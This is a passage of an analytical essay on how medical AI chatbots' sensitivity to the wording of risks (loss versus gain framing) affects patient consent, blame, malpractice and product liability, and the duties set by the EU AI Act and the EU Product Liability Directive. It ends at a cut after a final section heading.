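A common reason for holding machines to a higher standard than people is that a model can repeat the same error with everyone who asks, while a doctor who misjudges a risk affects only their own patients.

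Suppose 1,000 patients face the same decision, and the error rates are again invented. If each patient sees a different doctor, and doctors are wrong 20% of the time, about 200 patients get bad advice. If they all ask one model that has a 10% chance of being wrong about this decision, either all 1,000 get bad advice or none do. Relying on the model therefore halves the expected number of patients who get bad advice, from 200 to 100, but it brings a 10% chance that all 1,000 do.

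Framing sensitivity also makes second opinions less useful. If three doctors err independently and each is right 80% of the time, their majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. Asking one model three times adds little if it keeps repeating its error, and the models in Zhang and colleagues' repeat test gave the same answer to the same wording about 93% of the time. Switching models may not help much, since the loss wording raised all seven models' average risk ratings. A panel like MAI-DxO's would have the same weakness if its members shared an underlying model.

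However, people's errors cancel out only if they are independent, and framing errors are not. A hundred doctors given mortality figures, like physicians in McNeil and colleagues' study, would still be biased against surgery on average. Variety among doctors protects patients against one doctor's peculiar habits, but much less against wording that sways nearly everyone in the same direction.

An error that a chatbot repeats across patients is also easier to correct. A hospital that finds a framing effect in its chatbot can correct it for every patient at once by changing the prompt, but it has no comparable way to correct the same effect in 1,000 doctors.

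### Respecting a client's dislike of losses

Some people might defend a human-like adviser by arguing that it suits human clients. A good adviser serves the client's own values, and many clients dislike losses more than they like equal gains. An adviser that gives losses extra weight would then serve these clients better than one that weighs gains and losses equally.

This is a good reason to find out what clients would hate to lose, but it doesn't justify framing sensitivity, because the dislike is of certain outcomes and not of certain words. Suppose an operation has a 60% chance of improving a patient's walking by 10 points on some scale and a 40% chance of making it worse by 8. Using Tversky and Kahneman's loss-aversion figure of 2.25, and leaving out the other parts of prospect theory for simplicity, the operation is worth

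0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 to a patient who weighs gains and losses equally

0.6 × 10 − 2.25 × 0.4 × 8 = −1.2 to a loss-averse patient

The adviser should recommend the operation to the patient who weighs gains and losses equally and advise the loss-averse patient against it. The wording of the question affects neither calculation, because the reference point is how well the patient walks now, which is the same whether a leaflet gives the chance of success or of failure. An adviser that respected the loss-averse patient's values would therefore advise against the operation under both wordings.

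The adviser should also use the patient's values. The loss-aversion figure of 2.25 is only a median, and a model's tendencies come from its training rather than the patient. If a patient minds losses less than most people do, the advice would not suit them.

In *Consent's Been Framed*, Chwang argues that it is irrational to change one's values only because of the words one has recently seen. This responds to the possible defence that words change what people value, so that a patient who has just read "mortality" really does have different values for a while.

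Kahneman wrote that people who show framing effects wish they could avoid them, but many people disagree. McKenzie and colleagues tested his claim by giving participants both versions of a disease problem. Participants chose the sure option 71% of the time under the gain wording and 55% under the loss wording. They then rated whether answering the two versions differently was reasonable, on a scale from −3 to 3. Those who had answered differently gave an average rating of 1.3, and the others gave 0.1. Arguments for and against consistency barely changed the ratings. These figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension check. However, the participants were judging how someone might choose between disease programs. A person can find it reasonable to choose differently there and still object to an adviser whose recommendation depends on how a form is labelled.

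The argument is more persuasive if the wording is evidence of what the patient wants. A patient who writes about a 40% chance of failure may be especially worried about failure, and Zhang and colleagues accept that different advice may sometimes be justified when a question leaves out the person's preferences. But the wording is weak evidence, because the patient may have copied it from a leaflet. The adviser can ask how bad it would be if the knee got worse, and give the answer the same weight whichever wording the patient used.

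### Consent when every description has a frame

Besides receiving advice, patients read or hear a description of the risk before they agree to treatment. Hanna (2011) points out in *Consent and the Problem of Framing Effects* that a patient may consent under one description and refuse under another that is equally informative. It is then unclear whether the patient has really given permission.

Chwang compares framing to ignorance. Someone can validly agree to buy a bicycle without knowing the risks of cycling, but a patient who doesn't know the risks of surgery may not have validly agreed to it. He suggests this is because medical decisions usually have higher stakes and doctors know far more about them than patients do. He thinks both reasons also apply to framing, so medicine should move from informed consent to consent that is also "debiased", meaning that someone on the medical team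 has removed the framing effect. He argues that it isn't enough that the patient would have agreed anyway, just as doctors normally can't skip asking for consent just because they expect the patient to agree.

Others think that consent can be valid even when framing influences it. *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent* argues, against Hanna, that being prone to reverse a choice does not by itself invalidate consent. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* compares the patient to a customer who buys a couch after hearing that 90% of such couches last over five years. It argues that the customer's consent is valid even though the salesperson chose this wording because it makes a sale more likely, and that he has no duty to explain this. The paper also questions whether debiasing works, citing a lack of evidence that teaching people about biases removes them. It concludes that since doctors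 have to use some frame, they should pick the one that leads towards what the patient wants.

It argues in part that equivalent frames can't deceive because neither contains information the other lacks. This doesn't hold if the choice of wording conveys information. If surgeons usually give the survival rate, rather than the mortality rate, for better-than-average treatments, a surgeon who does so for a worse-than-average one can leave the patient with a false belief, even though every word is true.

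The argument for helpful framing also requires someone who knows what the patient wants and chooses the frame accordingly. A good doctor may do that. But if a chatbot's advice depends on the wording it receives, the frame can come from an accidental phrase in the patient's message or a label on a form, which nobody chose with the patient's wishes in mind. Even if the argument is right about doctors, it doesn't support relying on such a chatbot.

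*Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* objects to the alternative of showing patients both figures, such as "90 of 100 patients survive and 10 die", because one figure has to come first and the order matters. It adds that there may be no neutral way to present the information. Chwang rejects both the two-figure solution and the search for a neutral frame.

The experimental evidence is more encouraging. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Kühberger in which the framing effect disappeared once the sure option stated both outcomes, as it did in Druckman's experiment. But *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* notes that the effect can grow, vanish or reverse depending on whether the options state good outcomes, bad outcomes or both. A leaflet should therefore give both survival and death figures for every option, because giving both for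 surgery but only the survival figure for radiation might create a new framing effect.

Order effects are a reason to test the survival and mortality figures in both orders, but they don't justify withholding either figure. A patient who reads the survival figure first still sees the mortality figure and can ask about it.

When a chatbot advises a patient, both the model and the patient need the chances of success and failure. A model given both might still mention only the 40% chance of failure, so the deployer should also require its reply to state both.

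A hospital that has tested its chatbot knows how often the recommendation depends on the wording. A couch seller may have no duty to explain his sales technique, but the hospital's test results show how reliable the chatbot's advice is, and a patient would reasonably want to know that before agreeing to an operation. If the chatbot answers a patient's question differently when it is reworded, the patient should hear that before acting on either answer.

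## Who is blamed and who is liable when the advice causes harm

Suppose a hospital gives its patients no such warning. A patient with a damaged nerve in one hand tells the hospital's chatbot that an operation has "a 40% chance of not working" and asks whether to have it. The chatbot advises against it, a doctor approves the advice, and the patient waits. A year later, a surgeon says the operation would have been worth trying but can no longer help. Two of the patient's fingers are permanently numb. If the patient had written "a 60% chance of working", the chatbot would probably have answered "uncertain", and the hospital would have arranged a call with a surgeon.

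Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually held people responsible for a harm only if they had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what might follow. The four parties in this case meet these two conditions to different degrees.

| Party | Control | Knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient (user) | Chose the words | Had no reason to think the words mattered |
| Doctor (reviewer) | Could reject the advice | Saw a single defensible answer, which can't reveal a framing effect |
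| Hospital (deployer) | Could test the chatbot and restate every question with both chances | Could have found the problem with a simple test |
| Developer | Could train the model to answer equivalent wordings alike | Could know the general tendency, but not how the hospital would use the model |

The hospital seems to bear the most responsibility because it has the strongest combination of control and knowledge. The developer's share depends on what it told the hospital. If the developer knew from its own tests that the model's advice changed with the framing of a question and didn't tell the hospital, much of the hospital's responsibility would move to the developer.

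### Responsibility gaps

Some philosophers doubt that anyone is responsible in cases like this. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what the machine does. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither can predict, so blaming them would be unjust, but the machine can't be blamed either.

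The chatbot fits this description in one respect, since no engineer wrote a rule telling it to advise against operations when a patient mentions failure. But the hospital can still be blamed if it could have foreseen this kind of error, even if it couldn't have predicted this answer to this patient. After tests like Zhang and colleagues', it could have foreseen it. Matthias's gap is a more serious problem for biases that nobody has thought to test for.

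Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci replied in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that there are several gaps, with different causes and remedies. They distinguish:

- a culpability gap, where nobody deserves blame for the harm
- a moral accountability gap, where nobody can explain to the people affected why it happened
- a public accountability gap, where officials can't explain a decision to the public
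- an active responsibility gap, where the people who build and use a system don't see preventing harm as their job

The hand case has at least two of these. The doctor can't tell the patient why the chatbot's answer was no, and the hospital and developer may each have assumed that the other was testing for framing effects. Compensating the patient would fix neither problem. Assigning the testing to a named staff member would help with the second problem, and the results would let the doctor give the patient at least a partial explanation.

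Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing systems for "meaningful human control". This requires that a system respond to the reasons that matter to the people involved, and that at least one person understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. A chatbot whose advice about an operation depends partly on how the question is worded falls short of the first requirement, even if a doctor approves every answer, because the wording isn't a reason for or against the operation.

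### Why the doctor tends to get the blame

People's actual judgments of blame don't follow the table above. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, examined accidents such as the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. She found that blame tended to fall on the nearest human operators, even though automated systems had limited what they could do or understand. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, but one that protects the technology and its makers from blame instead of protecting the driver. Her evidence comes from a few case histories, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

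There is also some experimental evidence from medicine. Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist, and published the results in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. In one case the radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in the other a lung cancer. The participants heard either that no AI was involved, that an AI system had also missed the problem, or that it had found it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, give these figures for the brain bleed:

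| What participants heard | Sided with the patient |
| --- | --- |
| No mention of AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, with a figure for how often it misses bleeds | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer, again more than when the AI had missed it. Participants who learned the AI's error rate were less likely to rule against the radiologist.

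Some of this extra blame is reasonable. A bleed that the AI found was probably visible on the scan, and the radiologist had a warning. But jurors hear about the one correct alarm and not about the false ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and that the AI flags 27 of those and 63 healthy scans. Then 63 of its 90 alarms (70%) are false, and a careful radiologist has to dismiss most of them. To jurors who don't know the error rate, dismissing the alarm looks much more reckless than it was.

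How the radiologist works also affects the verdict. In a follow-up study with 282 participants, 75% found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had read the scan once, and 53% did when the radiologist had read it twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. The scan and the mistake were the same in both cases, so a hospital could protect its doctors from lawsuits by adding a second reading, even if it caught few errors.

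A 2025 viewpoint article in JAMA Health Forum by Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins and two co-authors cites research in which people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, healthcare organizations or regulators (Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, 2025). Bettelheim reports that Myers and his co-authors think this is because people see the operator as controlling the technology. On that explanation, people judge liability by control and overlook knowledge, which the reviewer in the hand case lacks.

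### Doctors are safer agreeing with the model

In the hand case the AI was wrong and the doctor agreed, whereas in Bernstein's two cases the AI was right and the doctor disagreed. The hand case is closer to the condition where both the AI and the doctor missed the bleed. In that condition, jurors were no harsher than when no AI was involved. This suggests that a doctor who approves bad advice faces less legal risk than one who overrules good advice.

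Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

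| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups rated a doctor who rejected standard advice as less reasonable than one who accepted it. When the advice was nonstandard, accepting or rejecting it made no clear difference to the ratings. The German physicians' ratings are particularly relevant because German courts rely on independent medical experts, whereas US juries weigh the testimony of experts called by each side.

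The differences are small, at most about 0.8 points, and the study measured reasonableness ratings rather than verdicts. Tacconelli and colleagues had to exclude nearly half of the US participants, and they tested only one medical scenario. Still, like Bernstein's results, these suggest that doctors gain little legal protection by rejecting a model's advice, even when the advice is unusual.

This is a bad incentive when the adviser is sensitive to framing. If waiting is a standard option for the hand, a doctor who overrules the chatbot's "no" and operates unsuccessfully is in the most exposed position in the table. The doctor's easiest defense is to approve the "no". Under the gain wording, the chatbot would have said "uncertain", leaving the doctor no firm recommendation to contradict. So the patient's phrasing could affect both the chatbot's advice and the doctor's risk in disagreeing with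 it.

### What doctors, hospitals and developers want

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants companies and hospitals to bear more of the liability. According to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026), the AMA's October 2026 framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and opposes some vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses make the customer cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's argument that patients are protected only if each party answers for its own part.

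In November the AMA went further and called for a liability shield. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA wants federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors if they had required the product's use. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

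The case for the shield is strong for framing effects, which the reviewer can't see, but much weaker for visible errors such as an overlooked allergy. The shield also fits poorly with the AMA's own view of the profession. In August, the AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) described clinical judgment and accountability as enduring responsibilities of physicians. A shield that covered every approved answer would give doctors less reason to exercise that judgment. A narrower shield could cover only errors that a careful reviewer couldn't have recognized.

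Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform, because flaws in a "black box" are hard to find. That complaint is reasonable for many flaws, but a hospital can test for framing sensitivity itself.

Developers often argue that the final decision belongs to someone else. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use, for instance, told users not to treat its models' output as a substitute for professional advice. According to Bettelheim, a software developer avoided liability in an Alabama case about a death after heart screening because its license left final medical decisions to doctors. Developers can also fairly point out that the hospital's instructions and forms affect the advice. But a license that leaves the decision to a doctor doesn't give the doctor the information needed to decide well.

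A proposal published in Nature in July 2026 would assign liability by how large a part AI plays in a decision. In the hand case, the hospital and developer would presumably bear more liability if the doctor approved the "no" within seconds than if the doctor examined the hand first. The proposal fits the control condition well, but the doctor's part is hard to measure, because someone who has already read the chatbot's answer may sincerely believe they reached the same conclusion on their own.

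### What the patient must prove in negligence

In a negligence claim, the patient must prove that the defendant had a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Tacconelli and colleagues describe this framework as common to the United States and Germany, with the burden of proof generally on the patient.

The doctor clearly owed the patient a duty, but a breach would be hard to show. The test is roughly what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances, and many competent doctors would have approved cautious advice about an operation with a 40% chance of failure.

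The patient has a better claim against the hospital for failing to test the chatbot. The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that a defendant is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Suppose a framing test costs $5,000 in staff time and would prevent a 2% chance of a $500,000 injury. Then P × L is $10,000, twice the cost of the test, so skipping it was careless by this standard. Real courts seldom do this calculation with exact figures, but it shows why a cheap and well-known test makes an untested chatbot harder to defend.

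Michelle Mello of Stanford offers healthcare organizations a similar way to judge their legal risk. According to Stanford Medicine, it is based on how likely the model is to make errors, how likely people are to catch them, how much harm the uncaught errors could do, and how likely injured patients are to get compensation. People are unlikely to catch errors caused by a framing effect, so a hospital that relies on its reviewers will underestimate the risk.

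The patient might also claim a lack of informed consent. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), a note in the Michigan Law Review, argues that doctors should have to tell patients when AI has played a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision, because this is a material fact under the reasonable-patient standard in American consent law. The rule would help the patient only if the chatbot's role was hidden, and in the hand case the patient knew they were using a chatbot. They didn't know that its advice depended on their wording, but the proposed rule doesn't require a technical explanation.

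### Product liability and the new European rules

Product liability, which concerns defective products rather than careless people, has been hard to apply to software in the United States. Stanford HAI (2024) reviewed 51 cases of physical injury involving AI or other software and found that developers were hard to hold liable because software is intangible and opaque. Courts have traditionally thought of products as physical things, although Stanford Medicine notes that this is changing.

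Lowe v. Cerner, one of the reviewed cases, resembles the hand case. According to ACSH, the court allowed a claim that a defective interface in drug-management software had misled physicians. The precedent is helpful but not exact, because that complaint was about how software presented information to people, while the complaint in the hand case is about how software responds to the way people present information to it.

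American claimants often also have to propose a reasonable alternative design. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School thinks patients may struggle to do this for AI products and to get information about how a product works, according to Medical Brief. An alternative is easier to propose when the claim is about framing, since the patient can suggest a chatbot that restates every question with the chances of both the good and the bad outcome.

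The European Union's new Product Liability Directive settles some of these issues. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A chatbot released earlier stays under the old rules unless an update changes it substantially. Software, including AI, counts as a product even if it is free of charge. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they don't have to show that anyone was careless.

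A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patient could argue that people are entitled to expect the same medical advice for the same odds. The developer might reply that the chatbot supplies information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the old directive, that inaccurate advice in a health column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The patient could respond that the defect lies in the software that produced the advice, not just in the words. The patient's argument seems stronger, but courts have not yet ruled on it.

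The directive also makes it easier for the patient to prove a claim. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the patient shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut these presumptions, but it can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient.

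The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. A saver who made a bad investment because a question was worded in terms of losses would need another kind of claim. The directive also applies mainly to manufacturers, so a patient who blames a hospital for skipping a test would normally still have to prove negligence.

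### Proving that the wording made the difference

An expert can test for a framing effect without explaining what happened inside the model. The expert can rerun the version that answered the patient, many times with the original wording and many times with another, and compare the answers. This avoids a difficulty often attributed to opaque models, that they make causation hard to prove. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* makes that argument about missed diagnoses and false alarms.

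Suppose the expert asks the question about the hand 100 times in each of three versions, with these invented results:

| Version of the question | "No" | "Uncertain" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The patient's loss wording | 90 | 10 |
| Gain wording | 20 | 80 |
| Both chances stated | 30 | 70 |

The gain wording shows that the chatbot is sensitive to framing. But a claim that the hospital should have restated the question depends on how the chatbot answers when the question states both chances. If that version had also produced 90 "no" answers, restating the question would not have helped this patient, and the hospital's failure to restate it would not have caused the harm.

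With the figures in the table, at most 30 of the 90 runs that ended in "no" would have done so anyway. So the chance that restating the question would have spared the patient the "no" is at least

(90 − 30) / 90 = 67%

and at most 78%, since the other 10 runs can account for no more than 10 of the 30.

This exceeds the usual standard of "more likely than not", but it covers only the advice. The patient must also have been willing to have the operation, and the operation must have worked. If there was a 90% chance that the patient would have gone ahead after talking to a surgeon, and these chances can simply be multiplied, the chance that restating the question would have saved the fingers is

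0.67 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 36%

The patient would therefore lose under the usual standard, despite strong evidence of a framing effect. Even if the first two steps were certain, the result could not exceed 60%, the operation's chance of success. If that chance were 20% or 40%, the patient could never reach 50%. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' test, wording mattered most when success was unlikely, so the patients most exposed to the effect may also find it hardest to win compensation.

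Some courts, including those of France and many US states, allow a claim for the lost chance itself. A 36% lost chance of avoiding a $500,000 injury would be worth $180,000. This approach seems fairer for framing effects, which typically take away a patient's chance of a better outcome rather than a certain cure.

### Records that make a rerun possible

A rerun works only if someone has kept enough to recreate the original conversation. The hospital should keep:

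- the patient's exact words, earlier messages in the conversation, and any form labels that the software added
- the hospital's instructions to the model and any documents the model retrieved
- the dated version of the model and its settings, including the limit on reasoning
- the full answer and any probability or confidence score that other software used
- what the reviewer saw, how long the review took, and what the reviewer decided
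- the results of earlier framing tests

The hospital has to keep the full conversation, because a summary may change the wording that the case depends on. These records contain sensitive health data, so the hospital also has to restrict access and set a date for deleting them.

The developer has to keep the model itself available. If it retires the version that answered the patient, an expert can test only its successor, which may be more or less sensitive to wording. A hospital's contract could require the developer to preserve each version for at least as long as patients can sue.

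The European rules give companies only a partial incentive to keep records of conversations. A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence it has, but a company that never kept the conversation has nothing to disclose. The patient could still rely on the presumption for cases that are excessively difficult to prove, but would first have to show that a defect or causal link was likely, which is hard without the records.

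Military secrecy can make a model's part even harder to establish. During the 2026 war on Iran, a US strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Palantir's targeting system Maven had helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told reporters he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He also said that a human makes the final decision. Nothing links the strike to a framing effect.

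## What regulators require of developers and deployers

Unlike liability law, which applies after someone has been harmed, regulation can require a developer or a hospital to look for problems beforehand. None of the main rules in the European Union or the United States mentions framing effects, so a rule would require someone to find or fix them only if its general wording covers them.

### Which uses the EU AI Act treats as high-risk

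The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways to become one. A system can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must assess under existing EU law, as with many medical devices. Or it can serve one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples on both sides of the line:

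| Use | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness for a loan or mortgage | High-risk |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for life or health insurance | High-risk |
| Ranking patients by urgency in an emergency department | High-risk |
| Answering a case handler's legal questions about one person's claim to care benefits | High-risk |
| Summarizing medical reports for a case handler who decides on healthcare benefits | Exempt |
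| Checking whether a health insurance claim is valid | Not on the list |
| Helping someone fill in a credit application | Not on the list |

Summaries are exempt on the assumption that the case handler also reviews the relevant information in the reports. Alessa and colleagues found that about a fifth of summaries had a different tone from their source. A case handler who reads only the summary would be exposed to that slant, and the reason for the exemption would no longer hold.

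The hospital chatbot that advised the patient with the damaged hand is not on the list, since it gives advice and doesn't decide who is entitled to care. It would probably still be high-risk as a medical device, because EU device rules generally require an outside assessment of software that informs treatment decisions. Investment advice is not on the list either. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

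Whether a system counts as high-risk depends heavily on what the developer says it is for. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that a system's "intended purpose" includes what its developer says in advertising as well as in the instructions. A developer that advertises a chatbot for choosing treatments would therefore struggle to avoid the rules by adding a disclaimer. A general chatbot that nobody markets for medicine can stay outside the high-risk category, even if many of its users ask about surgery.

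A hospital that turns such a general chatbot into a treatment adviser can take on the duties of the developer, which the Act calls a "provider". A 2026 amendment then requires the original developer to tell the hospital about "known limitations and failure modes" and to give it technical access for testing. This comes close to requiring a developer to disclose a framing effect it knows about. But the duty doesn't apply if the developer has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, as many presumably will. A separate rule requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of the model inside it to agree in writing on the necessary information, so a hospital could still use that agreement to insist on test results.

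### Would a framing-sensitive model breach Article 15?

Article 15 is the most promising rule for challenging a framing effect. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". They must also be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", particularly those that arise from their interaction with people.

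The sentence is about maintaining a level of performance over time, so a chatbot could satisfy it even if it answers "no" to a 40% chance of failure and "uncertain" to a 60% chance of success. Suppose, with invented figures, that surgeons find a chatbot's advice acceptable for 80% of gain-worded questions and 60% of loss-worded ones, and that patients use the two wordings equally often. If its overall score is 70% in both January and December, its accuracy is consistent, even though its advice depends heavily on the wording.

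The same chatbot illustrates a gap in the duty to declare accuracy. The developer must state its accuracy in the instructions for use. If every test question had a gain wording, the developer would honestly report 80%, but the accuracy for the hospital's patients would be 70%. Article 13 of the Act also requires the instructions to mention known or foreseeable circumstances that affect accuracy, but a developer that has never tested a loss wording may not know of any.

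The passage on resilience fits framing better. A patient's choice of words is part of the system's interaction with people, and two different answers to the same facts are an inconsistency in the ordinary sense. A developer could reply that describing an outcome as a loss is neither an error nor a fault, and that the passage is about keeping the system working when something goes wrong. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) supports a similar reading, since it interprets robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance. On that reading, someone has to show that one wording makes the advice worse, and not only that the answers differ. Zhang and colleagues' test did not measure whether the advice got worse.

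The developer would also point to the word "appropriate". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* page reproduces the Act's explanation that performance depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. This argument can also hurt the developer, because stating both chances before the model answers takes little effort and removed nearly all of the effect in Zhang and colleagues' test. It is hard to call a chatbot "as resilient as possible" if its developer skipped that step. The case against the developer is weaker for questions that contain no probability, because no remedy has worked nearly as well for those.

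A developer would probably breach Article 15 of the EU AI Act if its high-risk advisory system changed a third of its recommendations with the wording and the developer had never checked for this. It would probably comply if it had tested the system, restated probabilities where possible and disclosed any remaining sensitivity to wording. No court has ruled on this, and the Act sets no maximum rate of changed answers.

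Article 9, on risk management, comes closer to requiring a test. Developers of high-risk systems must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must test the system before release against measures and thresholds set in advance. Published experiments have shown framing sensitivity in medical advice, so developers would find it hard to call this risk unforeseeable. But the developer chooses the measures, so it could test diagnoses thoroughly without ever checking whether rewording a question changes the answer.

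Technical standards could settle what to measure. Once the EU has published a harmonized European standard in its Official Journal, a developer that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had by then published one such standard, on quality management. The others were still in development, after missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They include a draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, which would be the natural place for a test with reworded questions. If the final version has no such test, a developer could follow it, be presumed compliant and still sell a model whose advice changes with how a question is framed.

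### What reviewers and hospitals have to do

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what a reviewer must be able to do, including understand the system's limitations, override its output and stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and it affects the person reading the advice rather than the advice itself.

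A doctor who is aware of automation bias may be more skeptical of a firm "no", but still won't know how the chatbot would have answered the other wording. The requirement to understand the system's limitations is more useful. A developer could meet it by having the system answer both wordings in the background and alert the doctor when the answers differ. Article 14 doesn't require this, and a sentence in the manual might be enough to comply.

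Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must follow the system's instructions for use, assign competent reviewers, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Three of these duties have some bearing on framing.

A deployer that controls the input data must make sure that the data are "relevant and sufficiently representative". The label "Chance of non-recovery (%)" that a hospital's software pastes into the prompt counts as input data, since the system bases its answer on it. But the number 40 beside it is relevant and correct, and "representative" more naturally means that the data match the patients for whom the system was designed. Calling a label unrepresentative because it states only one side of a risk would stretch the word's meaning, though a regulator could argue for that reading.

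A hospital must monitor its chatbot according to the developer's instructions, so it must run paired tests if the instructions call for them. If they don't, it can probably comply without ever running one. A hospital that has reason to think the chatbot presents a risk must tell the developer and the authorities and suspend its use. This gives hospitals a reason not to test, because a test may reveal a risk that requires them to switch the chatbot off. However, the threat of a negligence claim encourages testing.

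The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for cases like that of the patient with the damaged hand, who learned only a year later that the operation would have been worth trying. By then, unless another law required the hospital to keep the logs, it could legally have deleted the ones an expert would need to put the same question to the model again.

### Later dates, and the argument about them

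Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

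The change covers the rules on classification and the duties of developers and deployers, including Articles 14, 15 and 26. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes that medical devices remain covered, while AI in machinery has moved out of the high-risk regime. But the amendment lets the Commission limit some duties, including those in Article 15, for products whose own safety law gives equivalent protection, so Article 15 may not apply in full to a medical chatbot. The Commission must specify these cases by August 2, 2027.

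Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A bank that starts using a credit adviser in November 2027 might never have to meet Article 15 if it makes no significant design changes. Few companies keep the same language model for long, but the amendment doesn't say whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes.

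The official case for the delay is that companies can't sensibly prepare for rules without the standards that explain them or the national authorities that enforce them. Starting on time would have raised costs and led to uneven enforcement. Banks were among those who welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

Critics object to the delay for opposite reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the amendment postponed them without easing them. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that civil society groups want the rules enforced in full.

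The official argument for the delay is only partly convincing for framing sensitivity. Without a standard, a developer can't know whether regulators will accept a system that changes 5% or 10% of its answers when questions are reworded. But the developer can already test for this by asking the system 50 questions in two wordings each, and the delay removes a legal reason to do so for more than a year.

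### Explanations and automated decisions

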